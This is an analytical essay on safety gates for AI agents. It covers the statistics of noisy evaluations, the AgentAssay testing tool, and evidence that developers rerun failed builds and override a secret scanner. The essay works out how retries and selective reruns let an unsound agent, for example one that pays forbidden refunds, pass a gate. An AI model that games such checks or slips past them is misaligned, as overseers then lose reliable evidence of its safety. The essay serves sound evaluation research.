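A developer whose change the gate has blocked wants to know the probability that the agent is unsound. This depends on how common unsound candidates are, as well as on the gate. Bayes' rule gives

P(unsound | block) = P(block | unsound) × P(unsound) / P(block).

If 10% of candidates are unsound, each in the subject of only one suite, then a single suite that covers the fault correctly blocks 0.781 × 0.10 = 0.078 of all candidates. It also wrongly blocks 0.038 × 0.90 = 0.034, for a total of 0.112. About 70% of the blocked candidates (0.078 / 0.112) are therefore unsound. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 candidates and repeats it for 20 suites.

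| | One suite | Twenty suites |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound candidates blocked, out of 100 | 78 | 89 |
| Sound candidates blocked, out of 900 | 34 | 483 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 70% | 16% |

With 20 suites, only about 16% of blocks stop an unsound agent, and the rest are false. The 16% includes unsound agents that the gate blocked only because an unrelated suite failed. If we count only failures of the relevant suite, the share is 14%.

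These results depend heavily on the assumption that 10% of candidates are unsound. If 30% were unsound, 90% of blocks would be correct with one suite and 42% with twenty. If a careful team and a careless team use the same gate, a larger share of the careful team's blocks will therefore be false, because it rarely proposes a bad change. The careful team's developers could come to distrust the gate even if they care about safety.

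A pass is still informative in both cases, since about 2.5% of the candidates that pass are unsound, compared with 10% of all candidates. All of these figures assume one attempt per suite and would change if the team could rerun a failed check.

### When the assumptions fail

Real scenarios vary in difficulty. Suppose a sound agent always passes 40 of the 50 and passes each of the other ten 75% of the time. Its average is still 95%, but the gate blocks it 2.0% of the time instead of 3.8%, because only ten scenarios have results that can vary. Bjarnason and colleagues' data show this effect. If all 500 tasks had been equally difficult for DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation between runs at temperature 1 would have been about 2.1 points, roughly twice what they measured.

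*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from repeated attempts at the same task. A high value means that another run will probably give similar results, but it doesn't show that the test suite represents real use well. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates variation across tasks from variation across attempts.

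Scenarios can also fail together. Suppose the order system is slow during one gate run in twenty, and the agent's pass rate then falls to 80% on every scenario. In normal runs it passes 95.8%, so the average is still 95%. A single suite now blocks this sound agent about 6.5% of the time instead of 3.8%. If the slowdown affects all 20 suites at once, the chance of at least one block falls from 54% to about 34%, because the bad results cluster in the same runs. A rerun during the slowdown would probably fail too, and the developer might mistake the second failure for confirmation of a real fault.

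Grader errors can do more damage than either effect. Suppose the grader catches every bad response but wrongly fails 3% of good ones. The sound agent's measured pass rate drops from 95% to about 92%, and its chance of a false block from a single suite rises from 3.8% to about 20%, so most of its false blocks come from grader errors.

### A third verdict for insufficient evidence

AgentAssay, the testing tool that Bhardwaj describes, does not force every result into pass or fail. It runs the agent n times on a scenario and calculates the observed pass rate, p. It then computes a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

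[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In Bhardwaj's example, the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 of 100 runs. The verdict becomes "pass" only at 180 of 200, where the lower end of the interval is just above 85%.

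With 50 runs and the same 85% requirement, the rule gives "pass" if 48 or more runs pass and "fail" if 37 or fewer do. The table compares this rule with the simple gate.

| | Sound agent (95%) | Unsound agent (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gate, 45 passes needed | 96% pass, 4% blocked | 22% pass, 78% blocked |
| AgentAssay's threshold rule | 54% pass, 46% inconclusive | 1% pass, 96% inconclusive, 3% fail |

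The threshold rule nearly eliminates both kinds of wrong verdict, but it leaves many results inconclusive. The second agent is exactly at the required rate, which is the hardest case to decide. AgentAssay's gate sends inconclusive results to a person, and one inconclusive scenario is enough to make the whole suite inconclusive. If a team applied this threshold rule to 20 separate tests with 50 runs each, a sound agent would almost never pass without human review. An inconclusive verdict reflects the evidence more accurately, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy, possibly under deadline pressure.

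For a deployment gate, AgentAssay compares the new version's pass rate with the old one's instead of using a fixed threshold. It gives a "fail" only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a minimum the team chose. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a drop from 95% to 85% takes about 150 runs of each version, if the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. The tool can save money by reusing stored runs of the old version, but the comparison may be unreliable if the supplier has silently updated the model since those runs.

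AgentAssay also reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. To distinguish an agent that passes 95% of runs from one that passes 85%, with the same error rates, the test keeps a score of how much better the 85% rate explains the results than the 95% rate. Each pass lowers the score by ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11, and each failure raises it by ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10. The test passes the agent if the score falls to −2.25 and fails it if the score rises to 2.89.

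An agent that never fails therefore passes after 21 runs, while an agent that fails its first three runs is rejected. One failure cancels about ten passes. On average, the test needs about 40 runs for the sound agent and 34 for the unsound one, compared with 50 for the simple gate. It wrongly passes the unsound agent 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the simple gate.

Bhardwaj's experiments provide little evidence of how well AgentAssay catches agents that have become worse. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. But the agents passed every run, so 22 is the number the test needs when nothing goes wrong. Bhardwaj also reports that AgentAssay's "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features such as tool use and response length, detected 86% of changes where pass/fail tests detected none. But the pass rate had not dropped, so the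 pass/fail tests had nothing to detect. The changes in behaviour that the fingerprints detected may or may not have been faults, and a gate that blocked on them could create a new source of false blocks. Bhardwaj plans experiments with deliberately introduced faults.

The statistical guarantees also require that runs are independent and that the agent does not change between them. Bhardwaj notes that a supplier may store and reuse earlier responses, limit the rate of requests, or update the model partway through a test. As precautions, Bhardwaj proposes varying the random seed, shuffling the order of runs and finishing testing quickly. When the judge is also a model, AgentAssay treats agent and judge as one random process, so its results do not show which of them caused a failure.

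### Rare failures

A safety gate often checks for events that should almost never happen, such as giving one customer another's address. Suppose the agent does this in one conversation in 1,000. A suite of 50 relevant conversations has less than a 5% chance of containing a leak, so the agent will usually get a perfect score.

If an agent passes all n independent runs of a check, a team can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. This estimate, called the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − r)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the true failure rate r. The solution is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

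For the retailer, 20 refusals out of 20 would show only that the agent pays fewer than about 15% of forbidden refunds. Fifty refusals out of 50 would lower that limit to 6%. To show that an agent leaks an address in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a leak, varied enough to represent real conversations. Running the same 20 conversations 150 times each would show only that the agent rarely leaks an address in those 20.

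A rule that allows no failures in 3,000 runs is also very strict on good agents. An agent that leaks once in 3,000 conversations, a third of the target rate, would fail the test about 63% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent could leak only about once in 58,000 conversations. The judge has to be just as reliable, since one that wrongly reports a leak in 1% of clean conversations would raise about 30 false alarms in every test.

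The cost of 3,000 runs depends on the agent. Bhardwaj's 7,605 short runs cost $227, about three cents each, so 3,000 would cost about $90. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would raise the total to between $15,000 and $45,000. Time may be a tighter limit for a gate that runs on every change. Each additional test of Maiorano's marketing assistant took about six seconds, so 3,000 tests in sequence would take about five hours.

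Teams can find rare failures with fewer runs if they write scenarios that provoke them, as the retailer does with customers who push for forbidden refunds. The failure rate in these scenarios doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, but teams can still use it to check whether a new version is worse than the old one. If a fixed rule in the software can make the forbidden action impossible, the team can test that rule directly and needs far fewer runs.

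## Rerunning failed checks and discounting their failures

The retailer's developer can rerun the same 20 conversations instead of rewriting the prompt. The rerun takes a few minutes and might produce the one extra refusal that the gate requires.

Developers of ordinary software have long been able to rerun failed checks, and researchers have counted several hundred thousand such reruns. There are no comparable counts for agent evaluations, so any forecast for agents has to rely on the software records and arithmetic.

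### Reruns at OpenStack

OpenStack is a cloud-computing platform that many companies develop together. When a build fails, a developer can post a comment containing the word "recheck", and the server repeats the build on the unchanged code. In its testing guidelines, the project asks developers not to do this just to see whether the failure goes away. It asks them instead to read the logs, try to reproduce the failure on their own machines and report any unreliable test as a bug.

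Many developers rerun failed builds. Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, in *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, examined 66,932 code reviews from 2012 to 2022 in four OpenStack projects. Each review covers one proposed change and every version of it that the author uploads, four on average. At least one build failed in 41,868 of the reviews, and developers reran a failed build in 55% of those. They reran builds for 26% of the 142,165 individual versions with a failed build. The percentage is higher for reviews because a review with several failed versions gives developers several chances to rerun.

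After about three-quarters of failures, developers did something other than rerun the build, such as uploading a corrected version or giving up. Reruns were much rarer when nothing had blocked the change, at 3% of versions with only passing builds. More than half of these rerun builds included advisory tests, so some developers may have been trying to clear a failure that didn't block the change.

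Of the 36,783 versions that developers reran after a failure, 42% eventually passed, 24% after a single rerun and 18% after several. The other 58% were still failing when the developers stopped. About 27,800 versions did not pass on the first rerun. Developers tried again on about 15,800 of these, and 41% of those eventually passed. A developer who has seen this happen a few times has some reason to try a third run before reading the log.

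Maipradit and colleagues consider a rerun justifiable only if the check passes on the first rerun, because developers could have avoided the other reruns by investigating the failure. This standard is strict, since developers can't know in advance whether a rerun will pass. The reruns used 187 years of computing time in total. The researchers estimated that the ones they considered avoidable cost about $1.1 million over ten years, which is probably small compared with the cost of the developers' time.

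In a survey of developers who had used the command, only 24 of the 936 invited gave valid answers. Nineteen of the 24 knew about the guidelines, and all agreed that reading the logs was practical. Even so, 58% said they reran half or three-quarters of their failures. Some explained that reporting an unreliable test rarely led to a repair. The respondents may not be typical, but their answers suggest that ignorance of the guidelines was not the main reason for reruns.

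### Why the rerun rates differ

Developers on other services appear to rerun checks far less. For *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020), Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues recorded 3.3 million builds as they happened in late 2019, because Travis CI overwrote the old result whenever someone restarted a build. For *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), Ge and Zhang collected nearly 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects in 2023 and 2024.

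Ge and Zhang found that 3.2% of builds had run more than once. In two-thirds of these cases, GitHub had held a first-time contributor's build until a maintainer approved it, then recorded the approved build as a rerun, so the rerun did not reflect doubt about a result. Excluding these cases leaves 52,610 rerun builds, about 1.1% of the total.

| Study | Share that developers reran | Result |
|---|---|---|
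| Maipradit and colleagues | 26% of failed versions | 42% of rerun versions ended with a pass |
| Durieux and colleagues | 1.7% of all builds | 47% of restarted builds went from failing to passing |
| Ge and Zhang | 1.1% of all builds, without approvals | 67.7% of rerun builds had a job that both failed and passed |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because the OpenStack rate covers only failures, while the other two also cover builds that passed, which developers had no reason to rerun. The Travis CI data allow a fairer comparison. Developers restarted about 4.7% of the roughly 951,000 builds that failed or stopped with an error, still far below OpenStack's 26%.

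Differences between the projects probably explain much of the remaining gap. On Travis CI, only people with sufficient rights in a project could restart a build, so outside contributors had to ask one of them to do it. OpenStack relies on large integration tests, which check that several components work together. These tests made up 60% of the 100 jobs that most often went from failure to success. The Travis CI figure is also an underestimate, because the researchers could not detect builds that developers restarted within seconds.

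The studies also define success differently. In the OpenStack study, success required the last result from each automated checker to be a pass. Ge and Zhang counted a build as changed if any one of its jobs had both failed and passed, even if another job still failed. In some of their cases, someone had fixed a problem outside the code between the two runs, such as by renewing an expired access token. Their 67.7% therefore doesn't show that GitHub users judge failures better than OpenStack developers do.

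Success rates also depend on which failures people rerun. On Travis CI, over 78% of restarts succeeded when the server had failed to install a dependency (outside code that the project needs), compared with 55% after a failed test. A developer who reruns only obvious network problems will therefore have a higher success rate than one who reruns everything, even if the checks are equally reliable. So a rerun success rate can't be used to estimate how often a gate is wrong.

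### Predicting which reruns will pass

Brus, Maipradit and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which OpenStack reruns would succeed, described in *Rechecking Recheck Requests in Continuous Integration*. They fitted it to 314,947 rerun requests made between 2014 and 2024, about 35% of which led to a pass. This rate is lower than the earlier study's 42% partly because every attempt counts separately, so a version that passes on its third rerun adds one success and two failures.

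Given one rerun that passed and one that failed, the model rates the one that passed as more likely to pass about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the model's explanatory power comes from the past success rates of the failed jobs and of the automated checkers that ran them. The number of lines the developer added or deleted made no significant difference.

A server could use such a model to skip reruns that are likely to fail. At a cautious setting, it would skip a third of the reruns that were going to fail, and 12% of all the reruns it skipped would have passed. At an aggressive setting, it would skip 99% of the failing reruns, but 33% of all the reruns it skipped would have passed. That is hardly better than skipping every rerun, in which case 35% would have passed.

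This kind of model would be unsuitable for an agent gate because it predicts whether the next run will pass, not whether the agent is sound. An unsound agent that scores near the threshold can pass by luck, and a team that automatically reran every evaluation likely to pass would give such agents extra attempts.

### Doubting failures more than passes

A pass after a failure shows that the result can vary, but the product may still have a fault. In Eck and colleagues' Mozilla sample, developers had to examine the product's code, rather than the test, for 34% of the flaky tests with concurrency problems. Another 24 tests that Mozilla staff had labelled as intermittent turned out to fail permanently when a developer came to fix them.

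Developers are aware of this risk. Of the 121 people in the survey by Eck and colleagues, 73% said that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable. They begin to trust its output less and may ignore a real failure.

Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, heard similar accounts from 14 practitioners. An engineering manager at a music company said that people ignore a flaky result "except it is an actual problem in a product". Another participant, asked for an example of a flaky test, described a memory fault that was discovered at a customer's site. The test's results had varied because the product was faulty, but the participant still considered the test flaky.

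Some companies build this kind of discounting into their tools. One senior engineer in the interviews used a system that scores each test on its history, and liked being able to move on when a failure was "90% flaky". Other developers rely on recognising a familiar error message. Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *230,439 Test Failures Later*, tested an automated version of that habit on 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects. Matching new failures to old ones worked extremely well in some projects and not at all in others, so success in one project is weak evidence that the method will work in another.

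The best evidence on whether people doubt failures more than passes comes from *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022). Gruber and Fraser asked 335 developers and testers to rate, from 0 (never) to 4 (always), how often failing tests are rerun without analysis and how often passing tests are rerun because someone suspects a hidden bug.

| Group | Rerun failures without analysis | Rerun passes on suspicion |
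|---|---|---|
| 102 people working with the carmaker BMW | 2.54 | 1.54 |
| 233 people recruited online worldwide | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Both groups | 2.08 | 1.86 |

Developers in the combined sample doubted failures more, but the whole difference comes from the BMW group. In the worldwide group, the averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, and the difference is not statistically significant. The result therefore does not show that developers in general distrust failures.

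However, the BMW group is more relevant to teams whose changes must pass automated checks. In that group, 96% used continuous integration, compared with 33% of the worldwide group, and 76% said that flaky tests very often or always hindered them in merging changes. They have an obvious reason to question failures but not passes, because only failures stop their work. The groups also differ in industry and team size, so the survey can't show that blocking caused the asymmetry.

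Doubting failures more than passes is partly reasonable with ordinary flaky tests. Most of the causes that Mozilla's developers identified were in the test code, and when the product is sound, a flaky test's passes are correct and its failures are false alarms. This reasoning is much weaker for agents, because an agent that should fail a check can also pass it by chance. A team that investigates only surprising failures would never look into those passes.

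### Real faults among the dismissed failures

Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) estimated what a team could lose by dismissing failures that look flaky in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. They used 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's servers rerun a failing test up to five times. If any attempt passes, the server labels the test flaky for that build and lets the build continue. If every attempt fails, the build fails, and the researchers attributed the failure to a real fault.

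They then trained a standard prediction method on the first 8,000 builds. The method predicts whether a test is flaky from the words in its source code. In the last 2,000 builds, real faults caused 2,320 failures, and the method labelled 1,768 of them (76%) as flaky.

The researchers applied the method to past data, so this figure shows what it would have missed. They did not measure how many real failures Chromium's developers ignored. The figure also counts failures rather than faults, and one fault can make hundreds of tests fail in the same build.

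The method scored 99.2% on the usual measure, the share of failures labelled flaky that really were flaky. A rule that called every failure flaky would have scored about 98.9%, because that was the proportion of flaky failures in those builds. Similarly, a developer on a team with a noisy gate who dismisses every failure as noise may be right nearly every time but miss all the real problems.

Of the 1,768 misjudged failures, only 463 came from tests that had been flaky in the first 8,000 builds, and the other 1,305 came from tests with no such history. A team that ignored just the previously flaky tests would therefore have dismissed about 20% of the failures caused by real faults.

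Removing the flaky tests would not have solved the problem either, because they were often the only ones that caught real faults. Such faults caused failures in 2,415 of the 10,000 Chromium builds, and in 1,766 of those (73%) every test that detected a fault had been flaky in at least one other build. The same may be true of agent evaluations, where the scenarios with the least stable results are often those in which the agent comes close to breaking a rule.

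Haben and colleagues could reduce missed faults only by accepting more false alarms. When they trained the method on individual failures instead of tests, it missed 20% of the real failures but raised about 19,000 false alarms in 2,000 builds. When they added each test's running time and history, the false alarms fell to about 2,800, but the method missed 42% of the real failures.

Even Chromium's standard for a real fault is uncertain, because a flaky test can fail several times in a row. Alshammari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rerun feature of a popular Java build tool confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. If some of the 2,320 failures were flaky, the method missed fewer real failures than reported.

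Firefox provides direct evidence that developers release software despite failed tests. Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, compared Firefox builds by the number of crash reports users sent. The median was two for builds that passed every test. For builds with at least one failing test, it was 508 among beta versions and 291 among production versions.

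These differences are large, but they don't show that the ignored failures caused the crashes. A build with more users will produce more crash reports, whatever its quality. A large or hurried set of changes could also cause both failed tests and crashes, including crashes that no test covered. The study is good evidence that a failed test signals a higher risk of crashes, but weaker evidence that fixing the problem it found would have prevented them.

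### Retrying and pooling an agent evaluation

The 50-scenario gate requires 45 passes. Suppose the team lets a developer rerun a failed evaluation twice, and any pass counts. The gate then stops an unsound agent, with a true pass rate of 85%, only if all three runs fail. A single run passes this agent with probability 0.219, so its chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − 0.219)³ = 0.524, or about 52%.

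Alternatively, the team could run all 150 conversations and apply the same 90% threshold to the total. The agent then needs at least 135 passes, and its chance of having no more than 15 failures is

Σ C(150, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(150−k), for k from 0 to 15, which is 0.049, or about 5%.

Both rules can use the same 150 conversations, but pooling counts all of them, while the retry rule counts only those from the successful run. The table also includes two compromises between the rules.

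| Rule | Sound agent blocked | Unsound agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 50 | 3.8% | 22% |
| Up to three runs, any pass counts | 0.005% | 52% |
| Three runs, at least two must pass | 0.4% | 12% |
| 150 conversations pooled, 135 must pass | 0.4% | 5% |
| One run, then 100 more and pooling if it fails | 0.2% | 23% |

The last rule suits a team that can't run 150 conversations for every change. It nearly eliminates false blocks and raises the unsound agent's chance of passing by only about 1.5 percentage points. A developer who suspects bad luck can still ask for more evidence, but can't discard the first run's results.

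More retries weaken the gate further. If a team copied Chromium's rule and allowed five reruns of the whole evaluation, the unsound agent would pass 77% of the time. Retries also weaken the retailer's refund test. An agent that refuses 85% of forbidden refunds would have a 44% chance of reaching 19 out of 20 in at least one of three attempts.

Rerunning only the failed scenarios is far worse, though it seems efficient and seven OpenStack developers in the survey asked for a version that would repeat only the failed jobs. With one retry per failed scenario, the unsound agent fails a scenario only if it fails twice, which happens 2.25% of the time, so it passes the gate 99.9% of the time. An agent with a true pass rate of 70%, which would almost never pass a single run, passes the gate 71% of the time.

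These calculations assume that scenarios are equally difficult and that runs are independent. If an agent consistently fails the same scenarios, retries help it less. Suppose it always fails five of the 50 and passes each of the others 94.4% of the time, so that its average is still 85%. It then passes a single run 7.6% of the time and at least one of three runs 21% of the time. The absolute risk is lower than in the earlier calculations, but retries still nearly triple it. Pooling repeated runs reduces the effect of chance on the 50 scenarios, but doesn't show how the agent handles situations they leave out.

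A pass after a failure also means something different for an agent than for ordinary code. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsound and the team uses one suite. If developers rerun every blocked candidate up to twice, about 64 fail at first and then pass, and roughly 30 of those are unsound. All 64 results are flaky by the usual definition, and many developers would ignore the original failures, even though nearly half were correct warnings. The few candidates that fail all three runs are almost certainly unsound.

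### Likely behaviour behind an agent gate

If nothing limits reruns, developers will probably rerun between a third and two-thirds of blocked agent versions at least once without changing them. This range is a guess that starts from OpenStack's 26% and goes higher because agent scores are noisier than build results and harder to act on. OpenStack's developers also reran builds despite guidelines discouraging it, and many agent teams will have no guidelines.

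Cost is the main reason the rate could be lower. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, so repeating 50 scenarios would cost $250 to $750, and somebody may have to approve the expense. Teams with cheap, fast evaluations should therefore rerun most often. The prediction would be wrong if logs from several teams showed that developers usually changed the agent after a block, or reran the check only after a recorded technical fault.

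Successful reruns will probably reinforce the habit of rerunning failed checks. With one suite and 10% unsound candidates, about 44% of first reruns would pass. A developer could easily conclude from this that the gate is unreliable, although about a third of those passes would belong to unsound agents. The developer couldn't tell from daily work which agents were unsound, because the harm they cause may appear only weeks later.

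Developers are likely to doubt mainly the failures. Few teams will rerun an evaluation that passed by a single scenario, even though that result is as uncertain as a failure by the same margin. Researchers could check this directly by using the logs to compare how often developers rerun narrow passes and narrow failures.

### Reruns after infrastructure failures

Sometimes a rerun is the right response, because the failed run never tested the change properly. Ge and Zhang manually examined samples of flaky failures on GitHub. A rerun solved all 15 of the network failures they inspected and all 15 failures in which a job had exceeded an outside service's request limit, although in the latter cases the developer sometimes had to wait for the limit to reset.

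Agent evaluations depend on more outside services than most software tests. The retailer's evaluation relies on the model's supplier, the model that grades the transcripts and a working copy of the order system. It also sends many requests in a short time, so request limits are a likely cause of trouble. If the grading model stops responding halfway through, the missing grades are not evidence that the agent pays forbidden refunds. Requiring the developer to edit the prompt before rerunning the evaluation would add a needless change.

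The team should decide whether a run was valid from the error logs, not from the score. Otherwise developers will look for technical faults only in runs that failed. An outage can also produce an undeserved pass, for instance if the scoring program leaves out conversations that received no grade. A team can avoid many of these disputes by checking that the outside services are available before it starts a test, and waiting if one is down, as one participant in the interviews by Habchi and colleagues described.

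A timeout in the log doesn't always excuse a failure. Suppose a timeout keeps an agent from confirming a purchase before a refund. The team can reasonably rerun the conversation if the agent said it couldn't confirm the purchase, but the failure should count if the agent paid the refund without checking.

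## Overriding a block: evidence from a secret scanner

If reruns don't produce the extra refusal, someone at the retailer could still override the gate and release the prompt with a score of 18 out of 20. Companies rarely publish records of overrides, but Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) obtained a year of them from a software company for *Why secret detection tools are not enough*. They studied a security check that blocked developers' code unless the developers overrode it, and they asked some of the developers who had overridden it why they did.

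### A gate that any developer could override

The check was a scanner that looked for secrets, which are passwords, keys or similar codes that one program uses to log in to another. Developers sometimes write secrets directly into their code because it is quick, but anyone who can read the code can then use them. The company, which the study calls XTech, scanned nearly every push (an upload of code changes to the shared repository). If a push seemed to contain a new secret, the server rejected it and showed an error message.

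The developer could then do one of four things:

- remove the secret from the files and from their recorded history
- abandon the attempt, by leaving out the file or giving up on that line of work
- make a one-time override, by adding a special string to the message that accompanies the change
- make a permanent override, by adding a marker that tells the scanner to ignore that finding in future (a suppression)

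Developers could use either kind of override without permission, but company policy prohibited uploading a real secret, however small the risk seemed. XTech also scanned later for secrets that had got through.

The scanner resembles a safety gate more closely than an ordinary build does, because a leaked password mostly harms people other than the developer, perhaps months later. Unlike an agent evaluation, the scanner always gives the same result for the same text, so the logs show how often developers override a check when they have nothing to gain from rerunning it.

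### The outcome of 142,000 warnings

Between June 2019 and May 2020, XTech's developers made 18 million pushes to 75,000 repositories and responded to about 142,000 warnings. The last column of the table gives the average number of further pushes between the first warning and the final action.

| Response | Warnings | Share | Average pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the secret | 37,000 | 26.2% | 6.6 |
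| Abandoned the attempt | 32,000 | 22.4% | 2.5 |
| One-time override | 63,000 | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| Permanent override | 10,000 | 7.2% | 0.6 |

Developers overrode 51.4% of the warnings. They received only about one warning for every 127 pushes, so constant interruption can't explain the high company-wide override rate.

Removing a secret took the most pushes, an average of 6.6, probably in part because repositories keep earlier versions of files. If a developer deletes a password from the latest version of a file, the push still uploads the earlier versions that contain it, so the scanner blocks it again. The average probably overstates the usual number of pushes, because a few warnings involved hundreds, which the researchers linked to code copied from other repositories.

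Developers who made a one-time override had pushed 2.6 times on average, which suggests that some of them tried to fix the problem and gave up. The logs don't show whether a second push was a real attempt at repair or just the same files again. The average of 0.6 for permanent overrides suggests that some developers added the marker before the scanner had blocked anything.

Nobody checked which of the 142,000 warnings concerned real secrets. The logs therefore record removing a harmless placeholder as a success and overriding a warning about it as an exposure. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 apparent secrets, but about 18,000 were inactive and came from five repositories. Many were fake credentials that GitHub used to test its software. XTech's scanner looked only at newly added text, so its share of harmless findings could be quite different, but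 certainly not all of its 73,000 overrides exposed real secrets.

### Overrides by a small group

A fifth of the developers who received at least one warning made 85% of the overrides. XTech may have had a small group of careless people, but the same pattern could arise if everyone were equally careful and some developers received far more warnings than others. For example, if 100 developers each override half of their warnings, and 20 of them receive 850 of the 1,000 warnings, those 20 make 85% of the overrides.

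Some developers probably received far more warnings than others. Configuration files, which hold the settings a program needs to run, made up 15% of the files scanned but 62% of the files with warnings, so anyone who maintained them would have seen warnings often. Rahman and colleagues also suggest time pressure, low security awareness and insecure practices in old code as explanations, but they did not test them. To do so, they would have needed each developer's override rate, and they report only the total.

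### The reasons developers gave

Rahman and colleagues sent a survey to 451 full-time developers who had overridden a warning in the previous seven days, and 113 replied. The survey included a link to the finding. It was anonymous because people in a pilot had worried about being blamed for security problems.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| It was not a real credential | 50 (44%) |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 16 (14%) |
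| It was real, and we will not remove it | 16 (14%) |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 (8%) |
| It was already in the code before my change | 7 (6%) |
| A written answer instead | 15 (13%) |

Half of the 113 respondents (57) therefore reported a false alarm or an old secret, while 41 (36%) said the credential was real. Counting written answers raises the second figure to 48 (42%). Four of the other 15 respondents described a real secret or a mistake by the developer, and three of the 50 who had said the credential was not real did the same when asked to explain.

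Most of the 16 people who planned to leave a real secret in place thought the risk was low. Eight said it was not a production credential (it belonged to a prototype, for example), and six said it protected nothing of significant value. One wrote that it was "an actual credential, but only for unit test purposes". Developers often have information about what a password opens that a scanner lacks. However, they may underestimate what an attacker could do with it, since access to an unimportant system can help them reach an important one.

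The nine who intended to remove the secret later could choose several reasons, and theirs were more practical. Four didn't know what to use instead of the written-out secret. Three had tried to remove it and found it too difficult in the time they had, and three said removing it now would put a deadline at risk. Two feared breaking other teams' services. Two said their project contained so many other exposed secrets that removing them all at once would cost too much.

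Three people are too few to show how common deadline pressure was. The survey offered deadlines as a reason only to these nine, and did not ask the 16 people who had already removed a real secret why they had first overridden the warning. Some of them may have wanted to upload their work that day and clean up afterwards, in which case time pressure was more common than the answers suggest.

People had little reason to falsely admit uploading a real password, so the 41 admissions are fairly strong evidence. The reply "It was not a real credential" is much weaker evidence, because it excuses the override and nobody checked it. The true share of real secrets among those who replied was therefore probably higher than 36%. We can infer less about the three-quarters who did not reply.

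The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of overrides. Each respondent answered questions about a single warning, but a small group made most of the overrides. If that group mainly maintained test files full of fake passwords, the share of real secrets among all overrides would be lower than the survey suggests.

Few respondents seemed hostile to the scanner. Of the 37 who added a comment, nine praised it, and one asked for a rule requiring managers to approve overrides. Seven asked for a way to suppress particular findings, a feature the scanner already had.

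### False alarms as an explanation

A common view is that developers override security checks because the checks are often wrong. More than two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. Secret scanners have deserved some of this criticism. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 repositories. Of the secrets reported by the most precise scanner, 75% were real. For the next two, the figures were 46% and 25%.

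False alarms explain many of XTech's overrides but, by a rough calculation, not all of them. If the survey result holds for one-time overrides in general, then 36% of that 44.2%, or about 16% of all warnings, were one-time overrides of real secrets. The assumptions most favourable to the common view are that every secret developers removed or abandoned was real and that every permanent override was a false alarm. Developers would then have faced a real secret in about 65% of warnings (48.6% + 16%) and overridden about a quarter of those. If some of the removed secrets were harmless, as seems likely, they overrode an even larger share of the real ones.

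The results by file type support this. Developers overrode warnings most often for key files, which exist to hold a key or certificate, so the scanner was unlikely to have mistaken ordinary text for a secret. The study's figures imply an override rate of about 58% for key files, compared with 45% for documents. But some key files are password-protected, and others contain certificates made only for testing, so many of these overrides may have been harmless.

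False alarms could also lead to overrides indirectly, because a developer who has seen many of them may override a warning without reading it and discover only later that the secret was real. This might explain some of the overrides by the 16 people who had already removed a real secret by the time of the survey. It is a less likely explanation for those who said that the secret protected little or that removing it would break another team's service, because those reasons would apply even if the scanner had never been wrong.

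More accurate scanners should therefore reduce overrides without eliminating them. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a filter that uses a language model to examine how the code uses a suspicious string. The filter removed 76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. At the same rate, it would have spared about 38 of the 50 XTech respondents who reported a false alarm, cutting overrides by a third, from 113 to 75. More than half of the remaining overrides would have involved secrets that the developers themselves called real. GitHub doesn't report how many real secrets the filter discards, so the filter might also cause scanners to miss more of them.

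### Newer evidence on overrides

No dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a blocking check, logged overrides and stated reasons, as XTech's does. GitHub could probably provide one, because it sells a similar scanner. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, anyone with write access to a protected repository can by default override a block after choosing one of three reasons. GitHub then records an alert, which it leaves open if the developer chose "I'll fix it later" and marks as closed if they chose "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive".

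This design makes the stated reasons less reliable, since two of the three reasons create no further work. It would also close the alert when a real secret is used in a test, which several XTech respondents described. An organisation can see its own counts of blocked and overridden secrets, and GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) announced further figures on requests for permission to override. GitHub does not seem to have published totals across its customers.

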